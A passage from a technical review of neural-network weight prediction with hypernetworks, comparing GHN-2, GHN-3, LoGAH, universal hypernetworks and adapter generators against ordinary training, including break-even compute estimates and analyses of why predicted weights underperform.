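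GHN-2 did better on CIFAR-10, where the correlation between predicted-weight accuracy and trained accuracy was 0.4. Knyazev and colleagues then ignored the predicted weights and instead averaged the lists of numbers that GHN-2 computes for a design's operations. They fitted a simple statistical model to these averages and the results of 500 trained networks, then used it to forecast the accuracy of 500 others. The correlation between forecast and trained accuracy was 0.8. GHN-2's internal description of a design evidently contains more information about its quality than the accuracy of its predicted weights does. The researchers also used the model to pick one of 100,000 new designs. It reached 97.26% after long ordinary training, close to the accuracy of designs found by specialised search methods.

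### Starting from predicted weights when images are scarce

Engineers who have few labelled images often start from weights trained on ImageNet and fine-tune them on their own task, which is called transfer learning. Knyazev and colleagues tried this with weights that GHN-2 had predicted for ImageNet. They replaced each network's final classification layer and fine-tuned the network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 per class. Starting from predicted rather than random weights raised accuracy from 41.0% to 56.4% for ResNet-50, from 33.2% to 41.4% for the vision transformer, and from 45.4% to 60.7% for a design from the DARTS search system.

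These gains are large, but brief ordinary training on ImageNet produces the same. ResNet-50 reached 55.4% when it was first trained on ImageNet for 2,500 steps, which took about 25 minutes on one processor. It reached 84.6% after five passes through ImageNet, which took roughly eight hours, and 89.2% after full training.

The benefit was larger in a second task, finding pedestrians in a collection of only 170 photographs. Scores are average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1 and counts a detection as correct if the network's predicted box overlaps the true one enough. ResNet-50 scored 0.197 starting from random weights, 0.560 from GHN-2's weights and 0.876 after full ImageNet training. The vision transformer scored 0.436 starting from GHN-2's weights, compared with 0.391 after five passes through ImageNet.

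A year after GHN-2, Knyazev's *Pretraining a Neural Network before Knowing Its Architecture* tested whether the same predictor helped with designs that appeared after its training. The predictor helped ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, less than it helped ResNet-50. Knyazev also found that the predicted weights were too similar to each other for gradient descent to improve them well, and that simple adjustments before fine-tuning improved both networks.

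When the GHN-3 paper repeated the CIFAR-10 test with 1,000 images, GHN-2's advantage over random weights shrank from 15 points to 0.2. ResNet-50 reached 61.8% from GHN-2's weights and 61.6% from random weights. The likely reason is that Knyazev and colleagues used a different fine-tuning procedure, taken from the 2022 paper, which helped the random start far more. GHN-2 kept its advantage in pedestrian detection, where ResNet-50 reached 54.9% average precision, compared with 21.3% from random weights.

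Starting from GHN-3's weights, ResNet-50 reached 72.9% in the repeated CIFAR-10 test, clearly better than from random weights. ConvNeXt rose from 48.0% to 55.3%, and Swin-T, a small transformer for images, from 46.0% to 51.8%. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 again gained a lot (14.5% to 27.8%), but ConvNeXt gained only 2 points and Swin-T lost slightly. A single ordinary training pass through ImageNet gave a better starting point than GHN-3's prediction in all six cases. ConvNeXt reached 69.1% on CIFAR-10 when it started from that single pass, and 95.6% when it started from full ImageNet training.

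### Starting from predicted weights on the same task

Transfer learning helps most when data are scarce. An engineer who has the whole dataset can train from random weights for as long as they like, so a head start from predicted weights may not last. When Knyazev and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-10, the network that started from GHN-2's predicted weights did better at first, but the one that started from random weights overtook it after about five passes through the data.

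On ImageNet, networks that started from GHN-2's weights were already doing worse after one pass through the training data than networks that started from random weights. Knyazev and colleagues report average accuracies of 16.0% from GHN-2's weights and 25.9% from random weights, each for a top ten of PyTorch networks. This comparison is unfair to GHN-2, because they picked its ten networks before the pass and the random start's ten after seeing the results. But GHN-2's weights also did worse when the networks were identical. ResNet-50 reached 12.8% from GHN-2's weights and 20.6% from random ones, and ResNet-152, a deeper version, reached 13.9% and 19.7%.

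GHN-3 reversed this. After one pass, 55 of the 74 PyTorch networks did better from GHN-3's weights than from random ones, by an average of 12.3 points. The other 19 did worse, by an average of 4.2 points. The average over all 74 was 25.4% from GHN-3's weights and 17.4% from random ones. Knyazev and colleagues tried the same range of step sizes for both starts and kept the best result for each, so tuning does not explain the early lead. Most of the losses were in the EfficientNet and MobileNet families. The ResNets gained most, with ResNet-50 reaching 43.7% from GHN-3's weights, compared with 18.2% from random ones.

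Predicted weights can be a good starting point even when the network performs no better than chance with them. Inception-v3, an older Google design, scores at chance with GHN-3's weights, but after one pass through the training data it reaches 40.6%, compared with 8.1% from a random start. Accuracy before training is evidently a poor measure of a starting point, since the predicted weights can be close to useful ones before the network can classify anything.

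After ten passes, the 74 networks averaged 51.8%, and the best, a RegNet, reached 68.0%. Knyazev and colleagues point out that this beats six fully trained networks in the collection, but those six are small or old designs. The results show that networks with predicted weights train normally, but the time saved by the prediction is unknown because there are no ten-pass results from random weights to compare with.

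Only three networks went through full training, each three times from every start. Their average top-1 accuracies were:

| Network | Starting weights | 1 pass | 45 passes | 90 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | random | 20.6% | 67.3% | 76.0% |
| | GHN-2 | 12.8% | 66.5% | 75.6% |
| | GHN-3 | 35.0% | 73.5% | 76.2% |
| ResNet-152 | random | 19.7% | 70.5% | 78.2% |
| | GHN-2 | 13.9% | 69.2% | 77.4% |
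| | GHN-3 | 34.3% | 75.9% | 78.1% |
| Swin-T | random | 18.4% | 72.7% | 75.6% |
| | GHN-2 | 15.8% | 70.3% | 75.8% |
| | GHN-3 | 27.1% | 73.7% | 76.4% |

For the two ResNets, GHN-3's lead of about 14 points after one pass shrinks by the end of training to differences of 0.2 and 0.1 points in opposite directions. For Swin-T, GHN-3 keeps a lead of 0.8 points. Repeated runs differed very little at that stage, so this gain is probably real under these conditions. But Knyazev and colleagues used a light training recipe for Swin-T to save computing, and the PyTorch version, trained with a heavier recipe, reaches 81.5%. Nobody has shown that the 0.8-point gain would remain with the heavier recipe.

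They also tried GradInit, which adjusts random weights using real images before training begins. It took about 1,700 seconds per network, while GHN-3 took about one second. With GradInit, ResNet-50 reached only 21.1% after one pass, but by pass 90 it matched GHN-3 at 76.2%, so the choice among these starting points makes little difference to a fully trained ResNet.

### The lead at the halfway mark

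At pass 45, GHN-3 is 6.2 points ahead on ResNet-50 and 5.4 points ahead on ResNet-152. This lead suggests that stopping early could save a lot of training, but part of it may come from the step size, *α* (the learning rate). Each step of gradient descent uses a small batch of images, so the slopes are noisy and the weights keep jittering around a good solution. The extra error from this jitter is roughly proportional to *α*, so when a training schedule cuts *α*, the jitter shrinks and accuracy jumps.

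In the ResNet runs, every random start began with the standard step size, *α* = 0.1. For the predicted weights, Knyazev and colleagues chose among 0.1, 0.025 and 0.01, but they do not report which. All runs cut *α* every 30 passes. If the GHN-3 run began at 0.01, its step size at pass 45 would still have been a tenth of the random start's, so it would have had less jitter and been closer to its final accuracy. The random start would then catch up as later cuts reduced its jitter, which matches the pattern in the table.

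Two further results make this plausible. In the one-pass tests on all 74 networks, the best single step size on average was 0.01 for GHN-3's weights and 0.1 for random weights. With Swin-T, where all the starting weights had the same choice of step sizes, GHN-3 led by only 1.0 point at pass 45. The Swin-T result is weaker evidence than it looks, because GHN-3's lead there was smaller from the outset (8.7 points after one pass) and the training used a different optimiser and a schedule that lowers the step size gradually.

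The step size probably explains some of GHN-3's halfway lead but not all of it. GHN-2's runs were tuned over the same three step sizes as GHN-3's, and they were still behind the random start at pass 45. So tuning the step size was not enough to put predicted weights ahead, unless it happened to pick 0.1 for GHN-2. Settling this would require running the random start with the lower step sizes too, or giving both starts a schedule that finishes at pass 45. For now, the 6.2 points are an upper estimate of what GHN-3's weights contribute.

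### Weights for low-precision networks

Phones and other small devices often run quantised networks, which store each number in 8 bits or fewer instead of the usual 32. Rounding the numbers this way lowers accuracy, by an amount that depends on the weights training started from. Yun and Wong trained small CIFAR-10 networks from about a dozen kinds of random weights and then rounded them to 8 bits. One design reached 79.5% accuracy from one kind of random start and 76.6% from another. After rounding, the first fell to 55.6% and the second to 74.2%. They report one result per combination, so the exact figures may be partly luck. Still, two starting points that seem equivalent after full-precision training can produce networks that lose quite different amounts of accuracy when rounded, and the 90-pass results for GHN-3 would not reveal such a difference.

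In the second half of *Starting Positions Matter*, Yun and Wong fine-tuned GHN-2 on 250,000 designs suited to phones. With weights it predicted, unseen designs of the same kind averaged 71.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at full precision and 70.9% after rounding to 8 bits. Accuracy fell to 37.2% with 4 bits for weights and for the values passing through the network, and to 11.2%, near chance, with 2 bits. Yun and Wong suspect that the predictions tolerate mild rounding because GHN-2 copies weights across channels, which keeps the channels' ranges similar.

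They then continued the predictor's training with the rounding built in, so it learned from the errors of the rounded networks. On networks deeper than those in its training set, accuracy at 4 bits rose from 30.7% to 50.3%, and at 2 bits from 10.4% to 23.1%. Networks without batch normalisation gained only 3.3 points at 4 bits and nothing at 2 bits.

These are useful results about adapting a predictor to a particular kind of target, but they do not yet support the study's claim to offer a better initialisation. Yun and Wong measured the predicted weights without further training and left training from them to future work. There is reason to wait for that experiment, because on full CIFAR-10 a random start soon overtook a start from GHN-2's predicted weights.

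### What a predictor costs, and when it pays

Knyazev and colleagues calculated that ordinary training on ImageNet takes about 10,000 times as long as GHN-2 to produce weights of the same quality. Petar Veličković, a researcher at DeepMind, said in Quanta Magazine that the results meant a significant cut in energy costs. The 10,000-fold figure leaves out the training of GHN-2 itself, which took 7.4 hours per pass on four processors for 150 passes, or 4,440 processor-hours (about 16 million seconds). Each prediction only matches half a pass of ordinary training on ImageNet, which takes some 2,000 seconds, so GHN-2 would have to predict weights for about 8,000 networks before it saved any processor time.

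GHN-3 needs a similar calculation. Let *C* be the cost of training the predictor, *R* the cost of one ordinary training run, and *s* the share of that run which the predicted weights save. The predictor pays for itself after

*N* = *C* / (*s* × *R*)

runs. According to Knyazev and colleagues, full training of ResNet-50 takes about 0.4 days on four A100 processors, so *R* is 1.6 processor-days. The largest GHN-3 took 4.8 days on eight A100s when it trained on eight architectures per update. This makes *C* 38.4 processor-days, or 24 times the cost of a ResNet-50. The best results, including those for full training, come from the version with 16 architectures per update. It took 7.1 days, so its *C* is 56.8, or about 35 times the cost of a ResNet-50. If a full run is 90 passes, the break-even points are:

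| Saving per ResNet-50 run | Processor-days saved | Runs needed, 8 architectures per update | Runs needed, 16 per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole run | 1.6 | 24 | 36 |
| Half the run | 0.8 | 48 | 71 |
| A tenth | 0.16 | 240 | 355 |
| One pass of 90 | 0.018 | 2,160 | 3,195 |

The top row would require predicted weights as good as trained ones, and GHN-3's are far worse. Saving half a run is also out of reach. ResNet-50 has 73.5% accuracy at pass 45 when it starts from GHN-3's weights, and it reaches the same accuracy some time before pass 90 when it starts from random ones. An engineer content with 73.5% therefore saves fewer than 45 passes, even before allowing for the step size. One who wants the full 76% saves almost nothing, so no realistic number of runs is enough. Knyazev and colleagues say that the best ImageNet results take about as many passes from GHN-3's weights as from random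 ones, and they recommend the method for small computing budgets. The bottom row fits an engineer who uses the predicted ResNet-50 without further training, since its 20.0% accuracy is about what one ordinary pass would give.

The number of training runs needed to break even depends on the architecture being trained. One that takes ten times as much compute to train as ResNet-50 needs only a tenth as many runs, if predicted weights save the same fraction of its training compute. However, the predicted weights needed a new search for the step size, while random initialization had a standard value that works. Three trial runs to find the step size can easily use more compute than the prediction saves.

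Knyazev and colleagues answer the objection about the compute needed to train a predictor by saying that they train each one once and release it publicly. Anyone can then get weights from it in about a second, on an ordinary computer and without the ImageNet images. For that person *C* is zero and every saved pass is a gain. They aim to help groups that can't afford long training runs, and the break-even table doesn't apply to those groups.

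The reply is partly fair, but anyone can also download trained weights for all 74 PyTorch designs for free, and these are far better than GHN-3's. Knyazev and colleagues therefore see GHN-3 as mainly useful for designs that have no trained weights yet, such as their 900 generated networks. Each predictor is also tied to the dataset it was trained on, so a new dataset requires training a new predictor. The ratio of predictor training time to ordinary training time is much worse for CIFAR-10 than for ImageNet, because ordinary training on CIFAR-10 is quick. Training GHN-2 would take about 420 hours on a single processor, while training ResNet-50 for 50 passes through the data takes about one hour.

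## Does weight prediction extend to larger models, new tasks and other predictors?

GHN-2 and GHN-3 predict weights for new arrangements of familiar operations, but only for the image dataset they were trained on. Since 2024, researchers have tried to extend weight prediction further. LoGAH predicts starting weights for networks much larger than any in its training set. The Universal Hypernetwork predicts weights for several designs, including other hypernetworks. Adapter generators turn the description of a task into a small add-on for a language model. These systems differ in whether the target's size, architecture or task is new to the predictor, so success with one is weak evidence about the others.

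### Larger networks: LoGAH

The decoder in GHN-2 and GHN-3 produces a block of fixed width, and wider layers get copies of it. A wider block would make copying unnecessary, but the decoder's own size grows roughly with the cube of the block's width. Zhou, Knyazev and colleagues (2024), in *LoGAH*, replaced the block with two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product is the layer's weights:

*W* = *A* × *B*

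If *W* has *m* rows and *n* columns, it holds *m* × *n* numbers. *A* has *m* rows but only *r* columns, and *B* has *r* rows and *n* columns, so together they hold *r* × (*m* + *n*) numbers. The smallest LoGAH uses *r* = 32. The convolution with 512 input channels, 512 output channels and 3×3 grids has 2,359,296 weights. LoGAH arranges them as a square of 1,536 by 1,536, and the two thin matrices hold 98,304 numbers, 24 times fewer. The saving increases with width. A layer of 1,280 by 5,120 has 6,553,600 weights, and its thin matrices hold 204,800 numbers, 32 times fewer.

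GPT-2-Large, a 2019 language model from OpenAI with 774 million weights, has layers of that size. The smallest LoGAH, which has 2.5 million weights, can predict weights for it. Zhou and colleagues estimate that GHN-3's design would need about 100 billion weights to do the same without copying.

All the channels in a wide layer can now differ, but *W* has low rank. Each of its rows is a weighted sum of the same 32 rows of *B*, so at most 32 of them are independent, while an ordinary 1,280 by 5,120 layer can have up to 1,280 independent rows. Gradient descent can remove this restriction later because it changes *W* directly.

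Here, the unseen architectures differ from the training ones in size. Zhou and colleagues trained LoGAH on 1,000 small vision transformers with at most 10 million weights, and separately on 1,000 small GPT-2-style networks with at most 30 million. GPT-2-Large is about 26 times larger than the largest of the GPT-2-style networks, but it has the same kinds of layer in the same order. It differs only in the number of layers, their width and the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation).

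Zhou and colleagues report no results for the predicted weights as they stand. Every score comes after further training, so LoGAH is evidence about initialisation only. They trained the vision transformers for 100 passes through CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, or 30 through ImageNet, from two kinds of random weights and from the predictions of four LoGAH sizes:

| Dataset and network | Better of two random starts | LoGAH, worst to best of four sizes |
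|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ViT-Small | 83.9% | 82.9–86.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-Base | 84.7% | 82.9–86.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-Small | 59.0% | 60.1–62.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-Base | 57.5% | 56.8–63.5% |
| ImageNet, ViT-Small | 63.2% | 59.0–63.0% |
| ImageNet, ViT-Base | 63.9% | 61.2–63.7% |

LoGAH helps on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, two of its four sizes do worse than a random start, and on ImageNet none beats the better random start. The largest LoGAH is not always the best, so an engineer would have to try several sizes.

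The results also depend on how many architectures LoGAH trains on per update. Starting from weights predicted by the smallest version of LoGAH, ViT-Large (307 million weights) reached 55.1% on CIFAR-100 when LoGAH had trained on one architecture per update, 59.9% with four and 50.4% with eight. Starting from random weights gave 55.6%. Averaging over eight architectures had clearly improved GHN-2, but Zhou and colleagues suspect that it made LoGAH fit its small training networks too closely.

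The gains for language models look larger. Perplexity measures how well these models predict the next word, and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. After 100 passes through WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2-Large reached a perplexity of 32.4 when it started from random weights and 24.1 when it started from LoGAH's weights. For GPT-2-Medium, which has 345 million weights, the figures were 22.3 and 18.8.

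The training in these runs seems far from adequate, though, because GPT-2-Large did worse than GPT-2-Medium with every set of starting weights, when it should do at least as well. Zhou and colleagues also used one very small step size, 0.000003, for both random and predicted weights, whereas they had tried five step sizes for the vision transformers. Such small steps probably hold back random weights more, since they have farther to go. The 8-point gain on GPT-2-Large could therefore shrink or disappear with better training. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that, because of the cost, they tested only their two smallest predictors on language, and only on WikiText. They also expect that LoGAH would need new training for designs that differ greatly from the transformer.

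### Other architectures: one weight at a time

*Universal Hypernetworks for Arbitrary Models*, an April 2026 preprint by Xuanfeng Zhou (not the Zhou who led the work on LoGAH), generates weights one at a time instead of in blocks. The generator's input includes ten numbers that give the weight's position, such as the layer's number and type, the output and input channel, and the row and column within a convolution's grid. Further numbers describe the whole network, each of its layers, and the task. A network with 270,000 weights takes 270,000 queries, which the program runs in large batches. A bigger target needs more queries but not a bigger generator, and no weights have to be copied or cut to size.

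Position is an awkward input, because neighbouring weights in a layer can have very different values, and neural networks learn smooth functions more easily than jagged ones. Xuanfeng Zhou therefore converts the position *x* into

cos(*Bx*) and sin(*Bx*)

where *B* is a fixed table of random numbers, unrelated to LoGAH's *B*. The table contains large values, so a small change in position gives a very different input. For a 20-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, this conversion raised accuracy from 66.4% to 89.9%. Ordinary training reached 90.0%.

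In that test the generator served only one architecture. For the test on unseen architectures, Xuanfeng Zhou defined four families of small networks, trained a separate generator for each, and held some members back. The convolutional families classify CIFAR-10 images, and the transformers sort news articles into four topics. The accuracies below are for generated weights without any further training:

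| Family | Training / held-out networks | Largest target (weights) | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, mixed depth | 80 / 20 | 463,018 | 88.4% | 84.3% |
| Convolutional, mixed width | 450 / 50 | 1,072,586 | 91.45% | 91.45% |
| Convolutional, mixed depth and width | 950 / 50 | 1,372,110 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Transformer | 950 / 50 | 1,086,212 | 90.6% | 90.7% |

These results are far better than GHN-2's average of 66.9% on CIFAR-10 and close to those of ordinary training. Xuanfeng Zhou did not train the members of each family separately for comparison, but four fixed networks with 269,000 to 851,000 weights reached 90.0% to 90.8% with ordinary training. Some members of the families are wider and might do better than that, so ordinary training could still have a small advantage.

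Two differences from GHN-2 explain much of the improvement. First, the families are very narrow. In the mixed-width family, every network has the same operations in the same order, and only the number of channels varies, by a factor of two at most. Second, each architecture received much more training. The mixed-width generator went through CIFAR-10 3,200 times and used one architecture per update, so each of its 450 training networks came up about 1,400 times, compared with less than twice for GHN-2's. Each update also used four times as many images per architecture as GHN-2 did.

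Another experiment casts doubt on whether the generator adapts the weights it produces to the architecture. Xuanfeng Zhou removed the descriptions of the network and its layers, leaving only the position of each weight. Accuracy on unseen networks barely changed, going from 91.45% to 91.41% for the mixed-width family and staying at 90.7% for the transformers. Without the descriptions, the weight at a given position is the same in every network, so a narrow network gets part of a wide network's weights. One shared set of weights works for the whole family here, unlike in the test by Brock and colleagues, where the correct descriptions mattered. Zhou similarly suggests that networks within a family are often alike enough to share weights. The descriptions mostly made early training more stable.

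The mixed-depth family shows how quickly this can fail. Its 4-point gap between seen and unseen networks comes largely from one held-out network, which was generated by the same random design rules as the others but happened to be deeper than all 80 training networks. If that network scored at chance, it would by itself lower the average of the 20 held-out networks by about 3.9 points. GHN-2 did much better with depth, averaging 60.5% on its deep test networks. This is probably because GHN-2 builds each layer's weights from the neighbouring operations, which resemble those in its training data even when the network is deep, while the Universal Hypernetwork is given a layer number that never appeared in training.

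The generator is "universal" in that its design can stay the same for convolutional networks, transformers and networks that process graphs. In most of the experiments, Xuanfeng Zhou trained it separately for each target or family. The exception was one generator trained on six tasks at once, with one fixed architecture per task. Its network for CIFAR-10 scored 89.3%, compared with 90.8% for ordinary training, and its network for the news articles scored 90.6%, compared with 91.9%. This test shows that one generator can encode the weights of several networks, but it does not cover unseen tasks, because all six were part of the generator's training.

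### A predictor that generates a predictor

A hypernetwork is itself a network with weights, so another hypernetwork can generate it. Xuanfeng Zhou tested chains of this kind on MNIST, a simple collection of handwritten digits. With the descriptions left out, the longest chain is

*θ*₁ = *H*(*θ*₀), *θ*₂ = *H*(*θ*₁), *θ*₃ = *H*(*θ*₂), *w* = *H*(*θ*₃)

where *θ*₀ are the weights of the first hypernetwork, *θ*₁ to *θ*₃ those of the three hypernetworks it leads to, and *w* those of the final digit classifier. The classifier's accuracy fell slightly with each level:

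| Generated hypernetworks in the chain | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|
| None | 98.4% |
| One | 98.3% |
| Two | 98.0% |
| Three | 97.4% |

Three levels raise the error rate from 1.6% to 2.6%. Most methods do well on MNIST, so the increase might be larger on a harder dataset.

Gradient descent, a hand-designed rule, trains the whole chain as one long calculation, so the chain is not an AI system that builds its own successors. At every step, the program generates the whole chain, runs the classifier on a batch of digits and computes its loss. Gradient descent then sends the correction back through the classifier and all the generated hypernetworks to *θ*₀, the only weights it changes. The program replaces the generated hypernetworks with new ones at the next step.

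Self-improvement would require a generated hypernetwork to generate better weights than the one that produced it, and the next hypernetwork to inherit that gain. In these experiments, each extra level made the result worse. The chain also needed a lot of human help. A person fixed the architecture at every level and cut the step size to an eighth for the longest chain. Before the main training, a separate phase had to match the average and spread of the generated weights to those of standard random weights, and training diverged without it.

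### New tasks: adapters for one language model

The largest language model in LoGAH's experiments has 774 million weights, and it still needed full training. Adapter generators leave an already trained language model unchanged and predict only a small correction to some of its layers.

The usual form of correction is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. *PRISP* (2026) gives it as

new *W* = *W* + *B* × *A*

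where *W* stays frozen and *B* and *A* are thin matrices. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, the correction takes 65,536 numbers and the layer itself 16.8 million, or 256 times as many. Zhou and colleagues took the idea for LoGAH's decoder from LoRA. A low rank restricts an adapter less, because the original weights remain in place and only the change to them is simple.

Engineers normally find *A* and *B* by gradient descent on examples of the task. Text-to-LoRA (Charakorn et al., 2025) instead uses a hypernetwork that takes a plain-language description of the task and, in one pass, outputs *A* and *B* for each layer the adapter changes. Drag-and-Drop LLMs, from the same year, takes prompts as input instead of a description.

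Earlier papers also generated adapter weights from descriptions. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) used an older type of adapter, a small module inserted into each layer. It first fine-tuned the language model on many tasks, with the task description as part of the input, and then trained a hypernetwork to turn a description into adapter weights. At test time, the hypernetwork received descriptions of unseen tasks. *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects* (2023) generated LoRA weights from a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that describe a dialect's features, so adapting to a new dialect requires only that list.

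The generators also differ in what they learn from. The hypernetwork in *Parametric Skills* (2026) learns as GHN-2 does, from the errors the language model makes with the generated adapter. Trained adapters can also serve as examples. *From Instance Training to Instruction Learning* (2024) guides its generator with fine-tuned adapters, 60 for the task types in one collection and 36 for another. Training whole networks as examples took too much computation, but adapters need much less. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, see such work as part of a wider shift towards treating the many trained networks now available as a kind of data. Besides hypernetworks, they describe generative models of weights, including some based on diffusion, the technique behind many image generators.

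The 2026 systems mainly let the generator take new kinds of input. *Parametric Skills* takes written instructions for a skill that an AI agent should have. *MoEGen* (2026) produces a different adapter for each input by selecting from a set of short learned codes and passing the selected codes to a shared hypernetwork. *vSFT* (2026) lists documents and code repositories as further inputs. It also uses an adapter generator to update an agent's weights repeatedly from a supervisor's verbal feedback.

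The same paper gives two advantages of generated adapters: people can store and edit them as text, and a new task needs no further training. These advantages make the adapters convenient but don't show that they are accurate. Judging accuracy on an unseen task requires a comparison with the language model given the same description in its prompt, since modern models can follow many instructions without an adapter. A single adapter trained on all the training tasks is also a useful baseline, because it shows how much of the performance comes from general practice and how much from the description. An adapter trained on the new task itself shows how much accuracy is lost by generating an adapter instead of training one. Even with these comparisons, a task that is new to the generator may be familiar to the language model from its own training.

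All of these systems vary the task and hold the architecture fixed. The generator's output has to fit the layers of one language model, and the correction works only with that model's existing weights. Replacing the language model means training the generator again. Adapter generators therefore do not test generalisation to unseen architectures, which GHN-2 and GHN-3 were built for.

### Small networks generated from three examples

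*On-the-fly Weight Generation* (Fehr and Torr, 2026) tests unseen tasks without using a pretrained language model. The tasks come from ARC-1D, a set of puzzles in which a hidden rule changes a row of coloured cells, for instance by flipping a block or moving it one cell. Three examples show the rule, and the solver has to apply it to a fourth row. A hypernetwork with 10,156 weights reads the examples and generates 1,204 of a tiny transformer's weights, almost all of them. The transformer, whose architecture is always the same, then has to solve the fourth row without access to the examples.

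Fehr and Torr used 14 rules, with 40 training puzzles for each, and made about 1,000 variants of every puzzle by changing colours and shifting cells. They trained one version of the hypernetwork with a label that identifies the rule and another with the examples alone. On new puzzles with familiar rules, the generated networks solved 93.0% with the label and 57.4% without it. Fehr and Torr also trained a separate network directly for each rule. These networks were twice the size of the generated ones and averaged 98.9%. The claim that generated networks largely match individually trained ones therefore holds only when the hypernetwork is given the label.

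Generated weights capture a puzzle's rule and not just its three examples. Fehr and Torr generated weights once, kept them fixed, and used them on other puzzles with the same rule. Accuracy stayed close to its level on the original puzzle.

For unseen rules, they withheld each of the 14 in turn and trained on the other 13. A puzzle counts as solved only if every cell is right:

| Version | Familiar rules | Unseen rules | Unseen rules, share of cells correct |
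|---|---|---|---|
| With label | 97.0% | 0.3% | 68.5% |
| Examples alone | 64.7% | 9.1% | 81.9% |

Fehr and Torr conclude that the label hinders generalisation. However, the comparison is somewhat biased towards the version without the label. An unseen rule has no label, so the hypernetwork trained with labels gets a blank instead, an input that never appeared in its training.

Three-quarters of the 9.1% average also comes from one rule, copying a pattern, for which the generated networks solved 96% of the puzzles. A multicoloured version of that rule was still in the training set. Three other rules scored 20%, 8% and 4%, and the remaining ten scored zero, so the average without pattern copying is 2.5%. Having a similar rule in the training set was not always enough. When Fehr and Torr withheld the multicoloured version and kept the plain one, the networks solved none of the multicoloured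 puzzles.

The results look better when scored by the share of correct cells. For the rule that moves a block by one cell, the generated networks got 92.0% of the cells right but solved no puzzles. However, many rules leave most of the row unchanged, so a network that returned the row unaltered would also get most cells right. Fehr and Torr do not report that baseline.

They also tried ten combinations of two familiar rules, such as mirroring a row and then filling in a block. The generated networks solved 1.0% of these puzzles without the label and 0.05% with it. Most of the successes came from one combination, removing stray cells and then mirroring the row.

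Fehr and Torr present the work as a proof of concept and did not measure whether it saves time, memory or computation. They suggest using adapters to extend it to larger models, and leave generating weights and architecture together to future research.

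## Why do predicted weights fall short of trained ones?

Unseen networks average 66.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with weights predicted by GHN-2, compared with 88.5% after 50 epochs of ordinary training. For designs like those in the predictor's training set, the main cause seems to be that one predictor has to produce weights for so many different designs. For designs that people use in practice, most of the shortfall comes from features that the training set lacks. Repetition among the predicted weights probably makes both problems worse. Many different weight settings can also make a network compute the same function, but this difficulty mostly affects another family of generators, which learn from saved networks and tend to copy them.

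### One predictor for a million designs

GHN-2 relies on amortisation, which helps when different cases have a lot in common. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with objects moving on different planets. The laws of motion are the same everywhere and only the strength of gravity differs, so training a separate model for each planet would waste effort. A model that already contains the laws can adapt to a new planet with little data.

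Sharing has a price when the shared part is too simple to fit every case. The toy hypernetwork *w* = *θ*₁ + *θ*₂ × *m* is a straight line, while the ideal weight for its networks, which output 0.8 × *m* × *w*, follows the curve 1.25/*m*. The line can meet this curve at two values of *m* but not at three. The table shows the line with the lowest average loss for different sets of training architectures:

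| Values of *m* in training | Weight for *m* = 1 (ideal 1.25) | Output for *m* = 1 (target 1) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 to 3 | 1.05 | 0.84 | 0.018 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.032 |
| 1 to 8 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.064 |

Ordinary training could bring the loss of any one of these networks to zero. The hypernetwork can't do that for all of them at once, and its compromise gets worse as the number of networks grows. A hypernetwork that could compute 1/*m* would bring every loss to zero, so the shortfall comes from limited flexibility rather than from sharing one hypernetwork among many networks.

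GHN-2 shows the same pattern. When Knyazev and colleagues trained it on a few architectures, its accuracy on those architectures matched that of ordinary training. As they added more architectures, that accuracy generally fell, while accuracy on unseen ones rose. They interpret this as a shift from overfitting to underfitting. The CIFAR-10 version of GHN-2 has 1.6 million weights, or 1.6 for each of its million training architectures, so it can't store a separate solution for each.

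This comparison also changes how much practice the model gets on each architecture. In a training run of fixed length, each of 100 architectures comes up about 17,000 times, and each of a million comes up less than twice. Some of the lost accuracy may come from too little practice on each one. Longer training did help the version of GHN-2 that used one architecture per update. On ImageNet, however, GHN-2's accuracy levelled off early, and Knyazev and colleagues stopped after 150 passes instead of 300. More practice would probably have helped little there. Larger versions of GHN-3 also did clearly better than smaller ones. Both results suggest that limited flexibility is a large part of the problem.

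### Repeated weights

If a predictor compromises between designs, its weights for different networks should resemble each other, and they do. Knyazev and colleagues predicted weights for the 74 PyTorch networks with GHN-3 and collected layers of the same shape. They treated each layer's weights as one long list and averaged the distance between all pairs of lists *a* and *b*:

distance = 1 − |*a* · *b*| / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

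The distance is 0 if one list is a multiple of the other, and close to 1 if the two are unrelated.

| Layer shape (output × input channels × grid) | GHN-2 | GHN-3 | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64×3×7×7 (first layer of many networks) | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.388 |
| 256×256×3×3 | 0.283 | 0.310 | 0.917 |
| 1024×1024×1×1 | 0.070 | 0.095 | 0.895 |

For the largest shape, GHN-3's layers score 0.095 for variety and trained layers score 0.895. A high score doesn't by itself mean the weights are good, since unrelated random weights would also score close to 1. Repetition isn't always harmful, since GHN-3 gives nearly every network the same first layer, more so than GHN-2 does, yet its networks are more accurate. The first layer of an image network detects simple patterns such as edges, and one good set of pattern detectors may suit many designs.

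A test that combined networks gives better evidence that predicted weights have a drawback. If several networks make different mistakes, averaging their outputs cancels some of the errors. Knyazev and colleagues did this with three ResNet-type networks on ImageNet. With GHN-3's weights and no further training, the average scored 21.1%, compared with 19.9% for the best single network. After one pass of training from random weights, averaging raised accuracy from 20.5% to 27.5%. The networks with predicted weights evidently make many of the same mistakes. One pass of training from GHN-3's weights restored much of the variety in their mistakes, and averaging then raised accuracy by 5 points.

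Weights also repeat within a layer, because the predictor fills wide layers with copies. This is a problem for fine-tuning in particular. Take a network with two hidden units, meaning intermediate values between input and output:

output = *v*₁ × *u*₁ × *x* + *v*₂ × *u*₂ × *x*

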